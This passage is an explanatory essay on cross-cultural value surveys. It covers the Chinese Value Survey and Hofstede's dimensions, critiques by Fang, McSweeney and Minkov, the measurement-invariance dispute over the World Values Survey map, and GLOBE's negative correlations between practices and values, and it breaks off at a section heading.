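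The group published its results in 1987 in *Chinese Values and the Search for Culture-Free Dimensions of Culture*. Like Hofstede, they ran the factor analysis on country averages. They found four factors and named the first "integration", which includes tolerance, harmony with others and solidarity. "Human-heartedness" includes kindness, patience and courtesy, and "moral discipline" includes moderation and having few desires. The fourth factor was "Confucian work dynamism". Respondents in countries at one end rated persistence, thrift, ordering relationships by status and a sense of shame relatively highly. Those in countries at the other end gave more weight to personal steadiness, protecting one's face, respect for tradition, and returning greetings, favours and gifts.

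The researchers compared their results with Hofstede's for the countries that appeared in both studies. Integration and moral discipline were both related to Hofstede's individualism and power distance, and human-heartedness was related to his masculinity. Neither Confucian work dynamism nor Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance had a counterpart in the other study.

The three matches support Hofstede's findings. Chinese scholars writing questions about chastity and filial piety had no reason to reproduce the pattern in IBM employees' answers about pay and managers. If that pattern had come only from the assumptions of the people who wrote the IBM survey, it should not have reappeared in a survey with different writers and questions.

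The IBM survey could not have found the unmatched factor. Its questionnaire did not ask about thrift, so no statistical analysis of the answers could have shown that countries differ in how much they value thrift. Surveying another 100,000 employees would not have helped, and neither would Berry's procedure for weeding out unsuitable concepts. The questions in the Chinese survey came from people who had grown up with different ideas about what matters.

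In a 1988 article, Hofstede and Bond also tried to explain the loss of uncertainty avoidance. They suggested that this dimension reflects a Western concern with absolute truth, whereas Confucius taught practical virtue and made no claim to possess the truth. But they offered this explanation only after seeing the result. The two surveys also differed in much more than their authors' nationality. The IBM survey asked employees mainly about work, while the Chinese survey, conducted more than ten years later, asked students about life in general.

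In an earlier paper, *Hofstede's Culture Dimensions*, Hofstede and Bond reanalysed the answers of students in nine Asian and Pacific countries to a list of values based on one by the American psychologist Milton Rokeach. They reported that they could identify all four of Hofstede's dimensions in these data. If so, uncertainty avoidance can turn up among students, and its absence from the Chinese survey has more to do with the questions than with the use of students. But the evidence is limited, because only six of the nine countries were also in the IBM study. With six countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual level. Hofstede and Bond compared five factors with four dimensions, which gives 20 correlations, so on average one of them would pass that test by chance.

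Changing the questions had a similar effect in Hofstede's own later work. In 1985 and 1986 he and his colleagues studied 20 organisations, or parts of organisations, in Denmark and the Netherlands. They interviewed nine people in each for two or three hours and used the interviews to write most of the survey, then added the questions from the IBM study. The organisations differed little in values but a good deal in daily practices that the cross-national studies had not covered, such as how tightly they controlled costs and punctuality. Hofstede advised anyone studying organisations in a very different country to start again locally instead of assuming that his six dimensions of practices would fit.

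The Chinese scholars wrote the questions but did not profile the Chinese themselves. Students supplied the ratings, and Bond's group chose and named the factors. Mainland China was not among the original 22 countries, though researchers added it later. The scholars' list was also only one of many possible lists. *A classification of Chinese culture* (Fan, 2000) used the forty values as the basis for a list of 71 "core values", which Fan believed could be found among Chinese people wherever they lived. A survey with all 71 might have produced different factors.

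### Long-term orientation and Fang's criticism

Confucian work dynamism attracted attention because it had a correlation of 0.70 with countries' economic growth from 1965 to 1984. Hong Kong, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea had the highest scores of the 22 countries, and all four had grown very fast. Bond and Hofstede thought persistence and thrift might help explain their growth.

The evidence for this was weak. The students filled in the questionnaires after the growth had happened, so the value they placed on saving might have been a result of prosperity rather than its cause. The four top-scoring economies are also neighbours with much shared history, and something else they had in common could have produced both the growth and the answers. Hofstede now makes a narrower claim, that the dimension correlates with savings rates and with the growth of poor countries.

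In 1991 Hofstede adopted it as his fifth dimension and renamed it "long-term orientation". He argued that persistence and thrift are oriented towards the future, and that tradition, face and the exchange of favours are oriented towards the past and present. The new name removed the reference to Confucius, which made the dimension easier to apply to Brazil or Sweden. But it also labelled respect for tradition "short-term", which is not how Confucius saw it.

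Tony Fang, a Chinese management scholar in Stockholm, objected to this in *A critique of Hofstede's fifth national culture dimension* (2003). He pointed out that the values at both ends come from Chinese teaching and that Chinese people hold them together. In the Chinese idea of yin and yang, opposites contain and complete each other, so he thought dividing these values into a positive and a negative group was a basic philosophical error. The division even put a sense of shame and the protection of face on opposite sides, though they seem closely connected. Fang also complained that several of the 40 values overlapped, that some were Taoist or Buddhist, that some English translations were inaccurate, and that students represented their nations poorly.

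Fang's main objection doesn't show that the statistics were wrong. Imagine a simplified index that subtracts the rating for tradition from the rating for thrift, both out of 9. If students in one country give thrift 8 and tradition 7, their score is +1. If students in another give thrift 6 and tradition 8, their score is −2. The first country counts as more long-term, even though its students rate tradition highly and see no conflict between it and thrift. But Fang is right about the interpretation. A reader who sees "long-term orientation: high" beside a country's name will assume that its people care little for tradition, and a Chinese reader could fairly say that this is false.

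Chinese scholars chose the values for the survey but were not consulted about what the results meant. An outsider's statistical analysis separated values that an insider regarded as belonging together.

Hofstede and the Bulgarian scholar Michael Minkov later rebuilt the dimension, replacing the Chinese scholars' questions with ones from the World Values Survey, a series of surveys of the general public. The new questions cover thrift as a quality to teach children, but also national pride. Hofstede and Minkov extended the dimension to 93 countries, about four times as many as Bond's version, with much better samples.

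### McSweeney's criticism and Hofstede's reply

The management scholar Brendan McSweeney made the best-known attack on the IBM study in his 2002 article *Hofstede's Model of National Cultural Differences and Their Consequences*, whose subtitle calls the work "a triumph of faith". He noted that some countries had few respondents, even though the study had 100,000 questionnaires in total. In Pakistan, for example, 37 employees took part in the first round and 70 in the second.

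McSweeney's deeper objection was that larger samples would not have solved the problem. To treat IBM staff as a sample of their nation's culture, Hofstede had to assume that every employee had the same company culture and that every occupation had the same culture worldwide, so that only nationality could explain the remaining differences. He also had to assume that the national culture could be found in any group within the nation. McSweeney said this assumed what Hofstede needed to prove, that each nation has one culture. If Italian salesmen and Italian nurses have different values, a study of salesmen can't show what "the Italians" value. He added that employees knew their management would see the results and might have answered accordingly.

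Hofstede replied irritably, calling the article a "diatribe" and observing that McSweeney was an accountant. But he also made the serious argument that McSweeney had ignored most of the evidence. From 1971 to 1973, Hofstede had given some of the IBM questions to 362 managers on courses at a business school in Lausanne. They came from about 30 countries and many organisations, and answered in English, yet the main differences between countries were the same as at IBM. This makes it unlikely that the differences came from IBM's company culture or from bad translation. It is weaker evidence that the differences extend to the rest of the population, since managers who attend an international business school resemble IBM staff in other ways, and there were only about twelve from each country.

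Hofstede put most weight on comparing the scores with outside data, which he called validation. *Culture's Consequences* reported about 90 significant correlations between the scores and other facts about countries, and the second edition in 2001 reported more than 400. For example, countries that score high for power distance tend to have more unequal incomes, and those that score high for masculinity elect fewer women to parliament. Chance is a poor explanation for all of these correlations, because only about one in twenty tests of meaningless scores would look significant at the usual level, and researchers would have needed about 8,000 tests to find 400.

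The correlations show that the scores measure something about countries, but not what. Individualism scores rise with national wealth, so they will tend to correlate with anything else that goes with wealth. People drive faster in countries with high uncertainty avoidance scores, though one would expect people who dislike risk to drive more slowly. Hofstede attributed the faster driving to stress in those societies. He may have been right, but stress could probably have been used to explain slower driving too.

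In his defence, Hofstede also cited repeat studies, including surveys of airline pilots, consumers, civil servants and the employees of a bank. He wrote that they usually confirmed most of the dimensions, "but different replications confirm different dimensions". This could also mean that some dimensions depend on who is surveyed, which was close to McSweeney's point.

The title of the reply came from Hofstede's habit of telling new students that culture doesn't exist, and neither do values or dimensions. He meant that they are constructs, like force in physics, which researchers should keep only as long as they help to predict behaviour. This is a respectable view of science, and it answers the charge that he believed in national cultures as a matter of faith. But it is hard to reconcile with his statement in the same reply that the dimensions probably have "centuries-old roots". It also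 makes the scores a strange kind of value profile, because if power distance is only a tool for prediction, nobody should read Malaysia's score as a statement of what Malaysians value. Hofstede knew that many readers do, and wrote that "at times my supporters worry me more than my critics".

Hofstede was willing to accept new dimensions if they were independent of the existing ones and correlated with outside measures. A value that mattered a great deal to one people but very little to anyone else would have been unlikely to meet these conditions.

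### The model today

The current version has six dimensions, the last of which, indulgence versus restraint, concerns how freely people enjoy life. Minkov, who helped develop it, has since become one of the model's more damaging critics. He tested the model on nearly 53,000 people in 56 countries and concluded that power distance was part of individualism versus collectivism. *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach* advises researchers, consultants and managers to reconsider using uncertainty avoidance and masculinity. It recommends a revised model that keeps individualism versus collectivism and a reworked form of long-term orientation. If the revision holds up, individualism versus collectivism is the only one of the four original IBM dimensions that remains separate. The reworked long-term orientation dimension derives, through several changes of name and questions,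 from the list that Bond collected in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

The same article reports that several national governments have launched large studies of their own cultures, based on Hofstede's model, to help design social and economic policies. An elected government has some standing to describe its citizens' values, a standing Hofstede never claimed. But if it uses his questions, it also adopts his choice of what to ask, and the article warns that unsound dimensions could lead to flawed policies.

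## The World Values Survey map and the dispute over comparability

The World Values Survey, from which Hofstede and Minkov took their newer questions, has reached more than 450,000 people in 120 countries since 1981, according to the Policy Institute at King's in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*. Its founder, Ronald Inglehart, and his fellow political scientist Christian Welzel used the answers to draw a map of the world's values, with a point for each country. Since the late 1990s a few researchers have tested whether the answers are comparable enough for readers to treat the distance between two points as a difference in values, and most have concluded that they are not.

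### How a country gets its place

The map's vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and its horizontal axis from survival to self-expression values. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the vertical axis measures how important religious doctrine is in a society, and the horizontal axis measures how far people plan their lives independently of obligations to their kin.

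Inglehart and Welzel used factor analysis, as Hofstede had for his dimensions, to derive the axes from ten indicators, five for each axis. Respondents count as more traditional if they consider God very important in their lives, think abortion is never justifiable, are very proud of their nationality, would welcome more respect for authority, and would rather teach children obedience and religious faith than independence and determination. They count as more self-expressive if they put free speech and a say in government above order and stable prices, think homosexuality can be justifiable, have signed a petition or might do so, trust most people, and are happy. The two axes account for more than 70 per cent of the differences between countries on these ten indicators, according to a description of the map on the website of KTH, the Swedish technical university.

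To place a country on the map, researchers weight each respondent's answers by how closely each indicator correlates with the axis, add them up, and average the totals across the national sample. Zero on each axis is the average of the surveys in the analysis, so a country's position depends partly on which other countries took part.

Happiness and trust are not values in the ordinary sense. If a woman has signed petitions for free speech all her life but is unhappy and distrusts her neighbours, her answers on two of the five indicators move her country's score towards "survival values". The indicators are grouped on one axis because countries with happier people also tend to have more trust and more petition signing, but a happy person need not be trusting or sign petitions. Hofstede's power distance index similarly combined what employees wanted with what they saw around them.

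Countries have kept much the same relative positions from one wave of the survey to the next, but they have also moved across the map. As people become richer and better educated, live longer and have fewer children, their descendants tend to move towards the upper right, where the secular and self-expressive countries are. The World Values Survey calls this movement "an emancipatory moral progression". That description breaks Hofstede's rule that a statement about national character should describe rather than judge. A devout Pakistani might accept her country's position on the map but would hardly agree that Swedes have made more moral progress.

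The latest complete wave of the World Values Survey is the seventh, which ran from 2017 to 2022. Its final update, in April 2024, added late surveys from India and Uzbekistan, according to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*. The two projects share a core of questions, and their joint file covers more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions. The eighth wave began in January 2024 and was due to run until 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*. As of May 2026, the World Values Survey's news list mentioned no release of eighth-wave data, so researchers still rely on the seventh. For example, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) used the seventh wave to judge how closely language models could match people's answers in 13 countries, comparing whole distributions of answers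 rather than averages.

### What an answer consists of

Researchers who test comparability begin with a simple model of how a person comes to give an answer:

answer = intercept + loading × underlying value + error

The underlying value is what the respondent really holds, which nobody can observe. The loading is how many points the answer rises when the underlying value rises by one. The intercept is the expected answer from a person whose underlying value is zero. The error covers whatever is specific to the person and the moment, such as a slip or a bad mood. Such errors mostly cancel out in a large sample, but an intercept that is too high in one country does not, because it raises everybody's answer there.

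Suppose that people in two countries rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable divorce is. In both countries, underlying permissiveness about family life averages 5 and the loading is 0.8. The intercept is 1 in the first country, so the average answer is 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5. In the second country, the translator chose a word closer to "excusable" than to "justifiable", which makes everyone answer one point higher. The intercept there is 2, so the average answer is 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6. The second country would appear more tolerant of divorce, though people in both hold the same values. A difference in intercepts can also hide a difference in values. If permissiveness in the second country averaged only 3.75, the average answer would be 2 + 0.8 × 3.75 = 5, the same as in the first.

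Seminar slides from LCSR (2015), a Russian laboratory for comparative social research, list possible causes other than a translator's choice, including poor sampling, national habits in using answer scales, and pressure to give the locally respectable answer. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, imagines two countries where nearly everyone approves of something equally strongly. If people in one country tend to tick "strongly agree" (4) and people in the other "agree" (3), the averages can differ by almost a full point on a scale that spans only three points. He adds that real differences in such habits are often small.

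Measurement invariance has three levels. Configural invariance requires that the same questions relate to the same underlying value in every country, with each loading clearly above zero. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. If the loading is 0.8 in one country and 0.4 in another, the same five-point difference in permissiveness between a grandmother and her granddaughter appears as four points in the first country and two in the second. Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well, and researchers need it, or something close to it, to compare national averages.

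Researchers have to infer whether intercepts differ between countries by comparing answers to several questions on the same value. Suppose the survey asks about abortion and homosexuality as well as divorce, each with a loading of 0.8 and an intercept of 1, and the first country averages 5 on all three. If the second country averages 6 on divorce and 5 on the other two, no single level of permissiveness could produce those averages with the first country's intercepts, so the divorce question must work differently there. But a set of questions can pass every test of invariance without being invariant. If the second country averages 6 on all three, its averages fit the model perfectly, and a researcher will conclude that permissiveness there is 6.25, even if it is actually 5 and some national habit has raised all three answers by a point.

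### What the tests found

Much of the dispute concerns Welzel's index of emancipative values, a later version of the self-expression index, which he uses for one axis of his own version of the map. It is meant to measure how strongly people claim authority over their own lives and how far they grant the same authority to everyone else. The index uses twelve questions in four groups. "Autonomy" covers whether people want children to learn independence and imagination rather than obedience, and "choice" covers whether they accept divorce, abortion and homosexuality. "Equality" measures whether they reject three statements that favour men in education, jobs and politics. "Voice" covers the priority they give to free speech and to having more say in government, at work and in their communities.

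José Alemán and Dwayne Woods published the best-known test in 2016, using all the survey's data from 1981 to 2014. They tested both the original axes and Welzel's newer indices and concluded that these measures were for the most part not comparable across countries, "except among a small number of Western post-industrial societies". For emancipative values, they reported results for only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, and three of those four each consisted of a single country.

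Sokolov tested all ten zones and found that the index as a whole lacked even configural invariance. In every zone at least one question, and usually more, had a loading close to zero or negative. He had to drop the free speech question in five zones before his software could fit the model. In three Western zones he had to drop the statement that men should have priority when jobs are scarce. The Western exception that Alemán and Woods allowed also looks doubtful. The pattern of loadings differed among the richest Western zones. Sokolov also cites a 2014 study in which the voice questions, which Inglehart had used for decades, were not invariant even across ten Western European countries.

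These failures do not prove that people understood the questions differently. Respondents answer the autonomy and voice questions by choosing from a list, so putting one goal first pushes the others down. Sokolov admits that ordinary factor analysis handles such questions badly. But the equality statements also failed, and respondents answer those by agreeing or disagreeing with each one.

Only the choice questions had high loadings in all ten zones. They still failed the usual strict tests, which force the loadings and then the intercepts to be equal across zones and check how much worse the model fits. On a common index where 1 is a perfect fit, researchers usually treat a drop of more than 0.01 as a warning. The index fell from 1.000 to 0.911 with equal loadings, and to 0.557 with equal intercepts as well. Sokolov then used a Bayesian method that allows loadings and intercepts to differ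 a little between groups, and under this looser standard the questions were comparable across the zones.

The article describes choice as comparable across all the survey's countries, but Sokolov is more cautious in his supplement. The sixth wave passed only after he let the question on homosexuality vary freely, and the fourth only after he removed Algeria, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. He also allowed differences between countries to have a variance of 0.05. His later article, *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, cites newer simulations in which ranking countries accurately required a limit of 0.005 to 0.01. By that standard, his evidence for comparing countries on choice is weaker than it first appeared.

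The countries that fitted worst in those two waves all had Muslim majorities. In most of them, people's views on divorce and abortion were correlated, but their views on homosexuality were largely unrelated to either. Sokolov's explanation is that Islamic law forbids homosexual acts but allows divorce and abortion in some circumstances. If he is right, the respondents understood the questions but did not share Welzel's category "choice", which groups homosexuality with divorce and abortion. Fang had made a similar complaint about long-term orientation, though in that case the statisticians had separated values that Chinese people hold together.

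The practical damage may be modest. Sokolov compared countries' raw averages on choice with averages corrected for differences in loadings and intercepts. The two sets correlated at 0.9 to 0.94 in three of the four most recent waves, and at about 0.82 in the wave with the worst fit. A country near the top of the raw list is therefore unlikely to belong near the bottom. But he could make this correction only for choice, because he had no acceptable model for the other nine questions.

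### Welzel's defence

In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, Welzel and Inglehart (2016) replied that their critics were applying the wrong test. Tests of invariance suit what statisticians call reflective measures, where one underlying value is supposed to cause all the answers. Three thermometers used on the same patient should agree, for example, because one temperature causes all three readings, and if they disagree, at least one is faulty. Welzel and Inglehart said that their index was formative, a total of how far people's answers support freedom in several areas of life. The parts of a formative measure don't have to agree, just as the total of a pupil's marks in mathematics, music and sport is still correct if the pupil is good at only one of them.

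They also argued that the index describes societies and need not describe individuals. In Welzel and Inglehart's view, a set of questions can "entirely lack convergence at the individual level" and still correlate strongly with other facts about countries. They proposed judging the index by those correlations. Across about 100 countries, their value measures explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in several dozen indicators of economic development, cultural history and the performance of institutions, which would be unlikely if the measures were meaningless.

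The argument was sometimes sharp. Maksim Rudnev, a Russian survey researcher, had tried with a colleague to test the self-expression index, but their models had failed to produce a solution. He criticised the 2016 article on his website, in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, and Welzel sent him a reply, which Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*. Welzel called the criticism "dismissive" and wrote that nobody who judged quality mainly by internal coherence could be happy with the article.

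Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes*, traced much of the trouble to the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. If half the people in one country accept divorce and the same half accept homosexuality, the two answers correlate perfectly. In a second country, half the people accept divorce but only 2 per cent accept homosexuality. Even if all of that 2 per cent also accept divorce, the correlation cannot be higher than about 0.14, because the other 48 per cent who accept divorce reject homosexuality. The correlations would differ even if the questions meant the same in both countries, because one of the averages is near the end of the scale. Welzel and colleagues concluded that a failed test cannot show whether people understood the questions differently.

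### The replies

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, answered that forms of factor analysis already exist for answers in a few ordered categories. These methods estimate how the underlying attitudes are related. In the second country above, where everybody who accepts homosexuality also accepts divorce, such a method would indicate a very strong relation despite the correlation of 0.14. Sokolov had used such a method in 2018 and the index had still failed, so arithmetic alone is unlikely to explain his result. But the method becomes unreliable when hardly anyone chooses one of the answers, as in some of the countries that fitted worst.

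Meuleman and colleagues also thought that Welzel had not given enough theoretical reason for calling the index formative. Sokolov had made the same objection in more detail. Judging from how researchers use the index, he thought that if the next survey left out one of the four groups of questions, they would estimate the missing part from the other three and carry on. A school could not estimate a missing music mark from a pupil's other marks in this way. Sokolov also pointed out that Inglehart and Welzel had used factor analysis to justify their measures before they rejected it as a test.

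He also could not see how a society's values could matter if individuals' values did not. In Inglehart and Welzel's own theory, prosperity changes what people want, and individuals who want freedom then sign petitions and join protests to bring about democracy. To test the theory, a researcher has to know that people who score high in Chile want roughly the same thing as people who score high in South Korea.

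The scores' strong correlations with other facts about countries are harder to dismiss, but they don't establish that the scores are comparable. Suppose that true permissiveness averages 5 in six countries, three of them rich democracies and three poor dictatorships. In the democracies, respondents are embarrassed to admit intolerance to an interviewer, which adds 2 points to every answer. The democracies then score 7 and the dictatorships 5, so the index predicts democracy perfectly even though the six peoples have identical values. Meuleman and colleagues argue more generally that anyone who validates a measure by its correlations across countries has already assumed that it is comparable. Fischer, Poortinga and colleagues, in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, accept that researchers can misuse invariance tests, but they report evidence of systematic bias in the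 survey's choice questions.

Sokolov estimated the effect in one case. Countries with higher scores for choice have fewer people willing to fight for their country. The correlation was −0.499 with the raw scores and −0.443 with the corrected ones, so bias had somewhat exaggerated the connection, but most of it remained. He also found that the index's success in predicting democracy came mainly from two of its four parts, choice and equality. The full index correlated with a measure of effective democracy at 0.83, choice alone at 0.81, equality at 0.73, and autonomy and voice each at less than 0.6. Voice added nothing significant when he put it into the same calculation as choice or equality. A high correlation for the full index is therefore little evidence that all twelve of its questions are good.

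Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, replied to both groups of critics by repeating the arithmetical argument, this time with a mathematical proof. The two sides still disagree. Bañez (2026), in *Shared and Divergent Value Structures in Southeast Asia*, analysed answers from the seventh wave in six neighbouring countries and found that the loadings of particular questions varied between countries, although three broad dimensions were fairly robust. The study was exploratory and did not formally test invariance, but it suggests that researchers cannot assume equal loadings even within one region.

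### When a score needs invariance

Welzel is right that a total is legitimate to calculate. If a researcher wants to predict which countries will become democratic, and the index does this well for countries and years not used to build it, the twelve answers need not have a common cause. Sokolov himself has since accepted this reasoning for another measure, which records how far people consider features such as military or religious rule essential to democracy. He thinks a researcher can reasonably treat these beliefs as separate mistakes, and he tested the measure by its correlations with other variables, much as Welzel had recommended.

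The critics' case is strongest when someone reads a country's score as the amount of a single value its people hold. It is safe to say that a country scores 0.4 on a twelve-question index. The claim that its people care less about freedom than Danes do is justified only if the questions measure the same thing in both countries and the intercepts are at least roughly equal. The map encourages such claims by giving its axes names such as "self-expression values". If Welzel and his colleagues defended the index only as a total, they would have to give up that reading.

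Sokolov thought the index was really a *normative* measure of how far a people's answers fall short of the standard of a liberal and equal society. This seems a good description, and it fits the World Values Survey's language of moral progression. A people can fall short of that standard for different reasons, just as two pupils with the same total can be bad at different subjects, so you can learn little from their score about what they do value.

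Researchers can also write better questions. Sokolov gives the example of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose 21 questions on values in the European Social Survey had problems with invariance. Schwartz revised them, and later tests found the new version approximately invariant across European countries. The World Values Survey has a reason to change its questions more slowly, because its researchers can follow a country over forty years only if they keep asking the same ones.

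### Whom people compare themselves with

Even well-translated questions may hide real differences if people compare themselves with those around them. The psychologist Steven Heine and his colleagues called this the reference-group effect in 2002. A man of average height in the Netherlands will probably not call himself tall, though he would be much taller than most people in Guatemala. Someone asked whether she respects her elders may likewise judge herself against her neighbours.

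Suppose we could measure respect for elders directly, and it averaged 8 in one country and 5 in another. In a survey, respondents rate themselves from 1 to 7, and they all take 4 to mean "about as much as most people here". Those with more respect than most answer 5 or 6, and those with less answer 2 or 3. Both national averages are then 4, so the survey shows no difference between the countries. In the earlier formula, the intercept is lower in the country with more respect for elders, by just enough to cancel the difference. If respondents only partly rate themselves relative to those around them, the survey will show a smaller gap than the real one.

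Heine and his colleagues noticed that specialists in both regions agreed that East Asians were more collectivist than North Americans, but questionnaires often failed to show it. The specialists might have shared a stereotype, so their agreement alone was weak evidence. The researchers therefore told participants which group to compare themselves with, and the expected differences became larger. They also found larger differences between people of different cultural backgrounds living in one country than between people in different countries. People who live in the same country have more of a common standard for judging themselves, which would explain this, although emigrants may not be typical of the people they left.

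An invariance test may well miss the effect. If people in a devout country compare themselves with devout neighbours on every question about religion, all their answers will be too low by a similar amount. The answers will still be consistent with one another, like the averages of 6, 6 and 6 in the example above, and the researcher will conclude that the country is less devout than it is.

Some questions behind the map are more exposed to this problem than others. The importance of God in one's life and pride in one's nationality have no obvious unit, so respondents may well rate themselves against their neighbours. Whether someone has signed a petition is a matter of fact. The questions about divorce and abortion are somewhere in between, because respondents judge an act rather than themselves, but "sometimes justifiable" may still sound bolder in one town than in another. Researchers can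 reduce the problem by asking about conduct, such as how often people go to a religious service, but this measures what people do, which may depend as much on the distance to the nearest mosque as on their faith.

### Comparable questions and the people's own questions

If a set of questions were truly invariant at all three levels, rather than just passing the tests, a researcher could confidently compare averages from Morocco and Denmark. This would settle much of the question of accuracy, but the result still wouldn't be the Moroccans' own account of their values. A question about how much people mind late trains might work identically in 90 countries even if none of the 90 peoples had thought it worth asking.

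A strict demand for invariance can move a profile further from what members would have written. Sokolov recommends choice as the best available measure of this family of values because it is the only part of the index that he could compare across the world. He says it succeeds because almost every society has had strict rules about sex and marriage, whereas the other questions draw on "abstract Western-centric ideas of political liberty and permissive parenting styles". The recommendation is sensible for his purpose, but it reduces a profile of twelve questions to three, on divorce, abortion and homosexuality, and few peoples would choose these three to sum up what they value. Any question about something that matters in only one place would have failed much earlier, as it would have under Hofstede's conditions for a new dimension.

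Insiders do help run the survey. According to Universitas Sebelas Maret's *World Values Survey Indonesia Wave 8*, psychologists at the university led the latest round in Indonesia with colleagues from Jakarta and Hong Kong, and Indonesian students collected the answers. Such a team is well placed to notice a bad translation or a question that embarrasses people. But it works from a common questionnaire, which has more than 200 questions in the eighth wave, according to Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Tracking the Pulse of the People*. A Moroccan who sees divorce and homosexuality as quite different matters can rate them differently, and Sokolov's model allows for this when he calculates her country's average, but nobody asks her why she thinks they are different.

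## The GLOBE study: people's own values and the values they see around them

The surveys behind Hofstede's scores and the World Values Survey map mostly ask people about their own wishes and opinions. In the 1990s the GLOBE project (Global Leadership and Organizational Behavior Effectiveness), led by the American management scholar Robert House, asked managers around the world to describe their society as it is, and then as it should be. On most subjects, the higher a society scored on one description, the lower it tended to score on the other. Researchers had generally expected the two scores to rise together, because they assumed that a people's values shape how they live.

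### Two answers about each society

Hofstede (2006) reports in *What did GLOBE really measure?* that between 1994 and 1997 some 170 volunteer researchers collected answers from about 17,000 managers in 62 societies. The managers worked for local companies in food processing, finance or telecommunications. Half answered questions about their society and half answered much the same questions about their company, so an average of about 137 managers described each society.

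House's team began with Hofstede's dimensions and expanded them to nine. For each dimension they wrote "as is" questions, whose answers they called practices, and "should be" questions, whose answers they called values. For example, uncertainty avoidance in GLOBE means relying on rules and procedures to make life predictable. In one pair of questions about it, managers rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that their society gives people detailed "requirements and instructions" to follow, and how far they agreed that it should.

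The team averaged the answers for each society and correlated the two sets of averages. A negative correlation means that societies scoring high on "as is" tend to score low on "should be".

| Dimension | What it concerns | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty avoidance | Rules and procedures that make life predictable | −0.62 |
| Institutional collectivism | Collective action and sharing of resources | −0.61 |
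| Power distance | Authority, rank and privilege | −0.43 |
| Future orientation | Planning and saving | −0.41 |
| Humane orientation | Kindness and generosity | −0.32 |
| Performance orientation | Rewards for improvement and excellence | −0.28 |
| Assertiveness | Toughness and confrontation | −0.26 |
| In-group collectivism | Pride in and loyalty to family or organisation | 0.21 |
| Gender egalitarianism | Reducing inequality between the sexes | 0.32 |

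All of these except the 0.21 for in-group collectivism are statistically significant.

Averages for two groups of countries show the pattern for uncertainty avoidance. *Appendix 6 GLOBE Practices* gives the existing level as managers rated it, and *Appendix 7 GLOBE Values* gives the level they thought right. Managers in seven English-speaking samples rated the existing level at 4.42 and thought 4.09 was right, so they wanted slightly less order than they reported. Managers in five Middle Eastern countries rated it at 3.91 and thought 4.99 was right, so they wanted more.

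GLOBE's *An overview of the 2004 study* describes the "should be" scores as what each country "aspires to be". That is a broad claim to base on the answers of a hundred or so middle managers per country, who may not want the same things as farmers or their own staff.

### Wanting more of what is scarce

Maseland and van Hoorn's *Explaining the Negative Correlation between Values and Practices* (2009) argues that the puzzle is resolved by diminishing marginal utility, the economic principle that the more people have of something, the less they value a little more of it. The paper rewrites one of GLOBE's questions to ask whether people in power should increase or decrease society's consumption of bread. If the government has been destroying bread, hungry citizens will answer "increase". If it has handed out huge numbers of free loaves, the same citizens will answer "decrease", though they like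 bread as much as before.

Maseland and van Hoorn distinguish the general weight a person gives to a good from how much one more unit of it is worth to her. Suppose, as economists often do for simplicity, that one more unit is worth the weight divided by the amount she already has. In one country, people give order a weight of 6 and have 6 units of it, so one more unit is worth 1 to them. In another, the weight is 3 and the amount is 2, so one more unit is worth 1.5. People in the first country care twice as much about order and have built a more orderly society, as one would expect if values drive practices. But a survey that measures the wish for more order would rank the second country higher.

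If this is right, a "should be" score doesn't show what a people value in the ordinary sense. Egyptian managers wanted much more uncertainty avoidance than American ones (5.36 against 4.00), but the difference might come from their circumstances. Maseland and van Hoorn thought that value surveys in general, including Hofstede's, measure a mix of values and these marginal preferences, in unknown proportions.

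GLOBE's researchers had offered a looser version of the same idea. In their 2004 book they concluded that values and practices influence each other. Two years later they suggested that people who are deprived of something want it more. *Negative practice–value correlations in the GLOBE data* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2010) quotes the team's observation that societies already high on performance orientation wanted more of it, but wanted a smaller increase than societies that were low.

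Smaller steps are not enough to produce a negative correlation. If one country is at 5 and another is at 3, and both want to reach 6, their steps are 1 and 3 but their "should be" scores are the same. For the correlation to be negative, the country at 3 has to want a *higher* level than the country at 5. That could happen if managers took "should be" to mean "should become" and rated how much they wanted a change instead of the level they wanted. So the economic explanation depends on how managers read the questions.

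### The wording of the questions

In *GLOBE practices and values*, Brewer and Venaik (2010) concluded that the questionnaire doesn't ask for marginal preferences, because very few of its questions contain words such as "more" or "less". They accepted that existing practices may shape people's values, and thought that different dimensions probably needed different explanations. Taras and colleagues replied that respondents would supply the missing words themselves, so "people should be encouraged to be tough" means much the same as "people should be encouraged to be tougher". That doesn't seem to follow, since a Spartan could agree that people should be tough and still think that his neighbours were tough enough.

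GLOBE's published list of questions allows a rough check. Only two of the "should be" questions explicitly concern a change. One asks whether powerful people should increase or decrease their distance from the less powerful. The other asks whether society would be better managed with more women in authority "than there are now". This second question belongs to gender egalitarianism, the only dimension with a significant positive correlation. It is only one of that dimension's five questions, but the list makes it hard to argue that explicit talk of change produced the negative results.

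The list also shows that the questions in many of the pairs don't match. For humane orientation, managers said whether people in their society *are* generous or concerned about others, and then whether people should be *encouraged* to be concerned about others. A manager with kind neighbours could think that they need no encouragement. The questions on assertiveness have the same form, so the wording may account for some of the negative correlation on both dimensions. For in-group collectivism, the "as is" questions include whether ageing parents live with their children, while the "should be" questions include how much pride people should take in their society, so the correlation of 0.21 is partly between family life and patriotism.

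The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Managers described their society first and answered the "should be" questions later, so Taras and colleagues suspected that the managers treated their first description as a starting point to correct. Researchers could test this by giving half of a new sample the questions in reverse order.

### Hofstede's explanation

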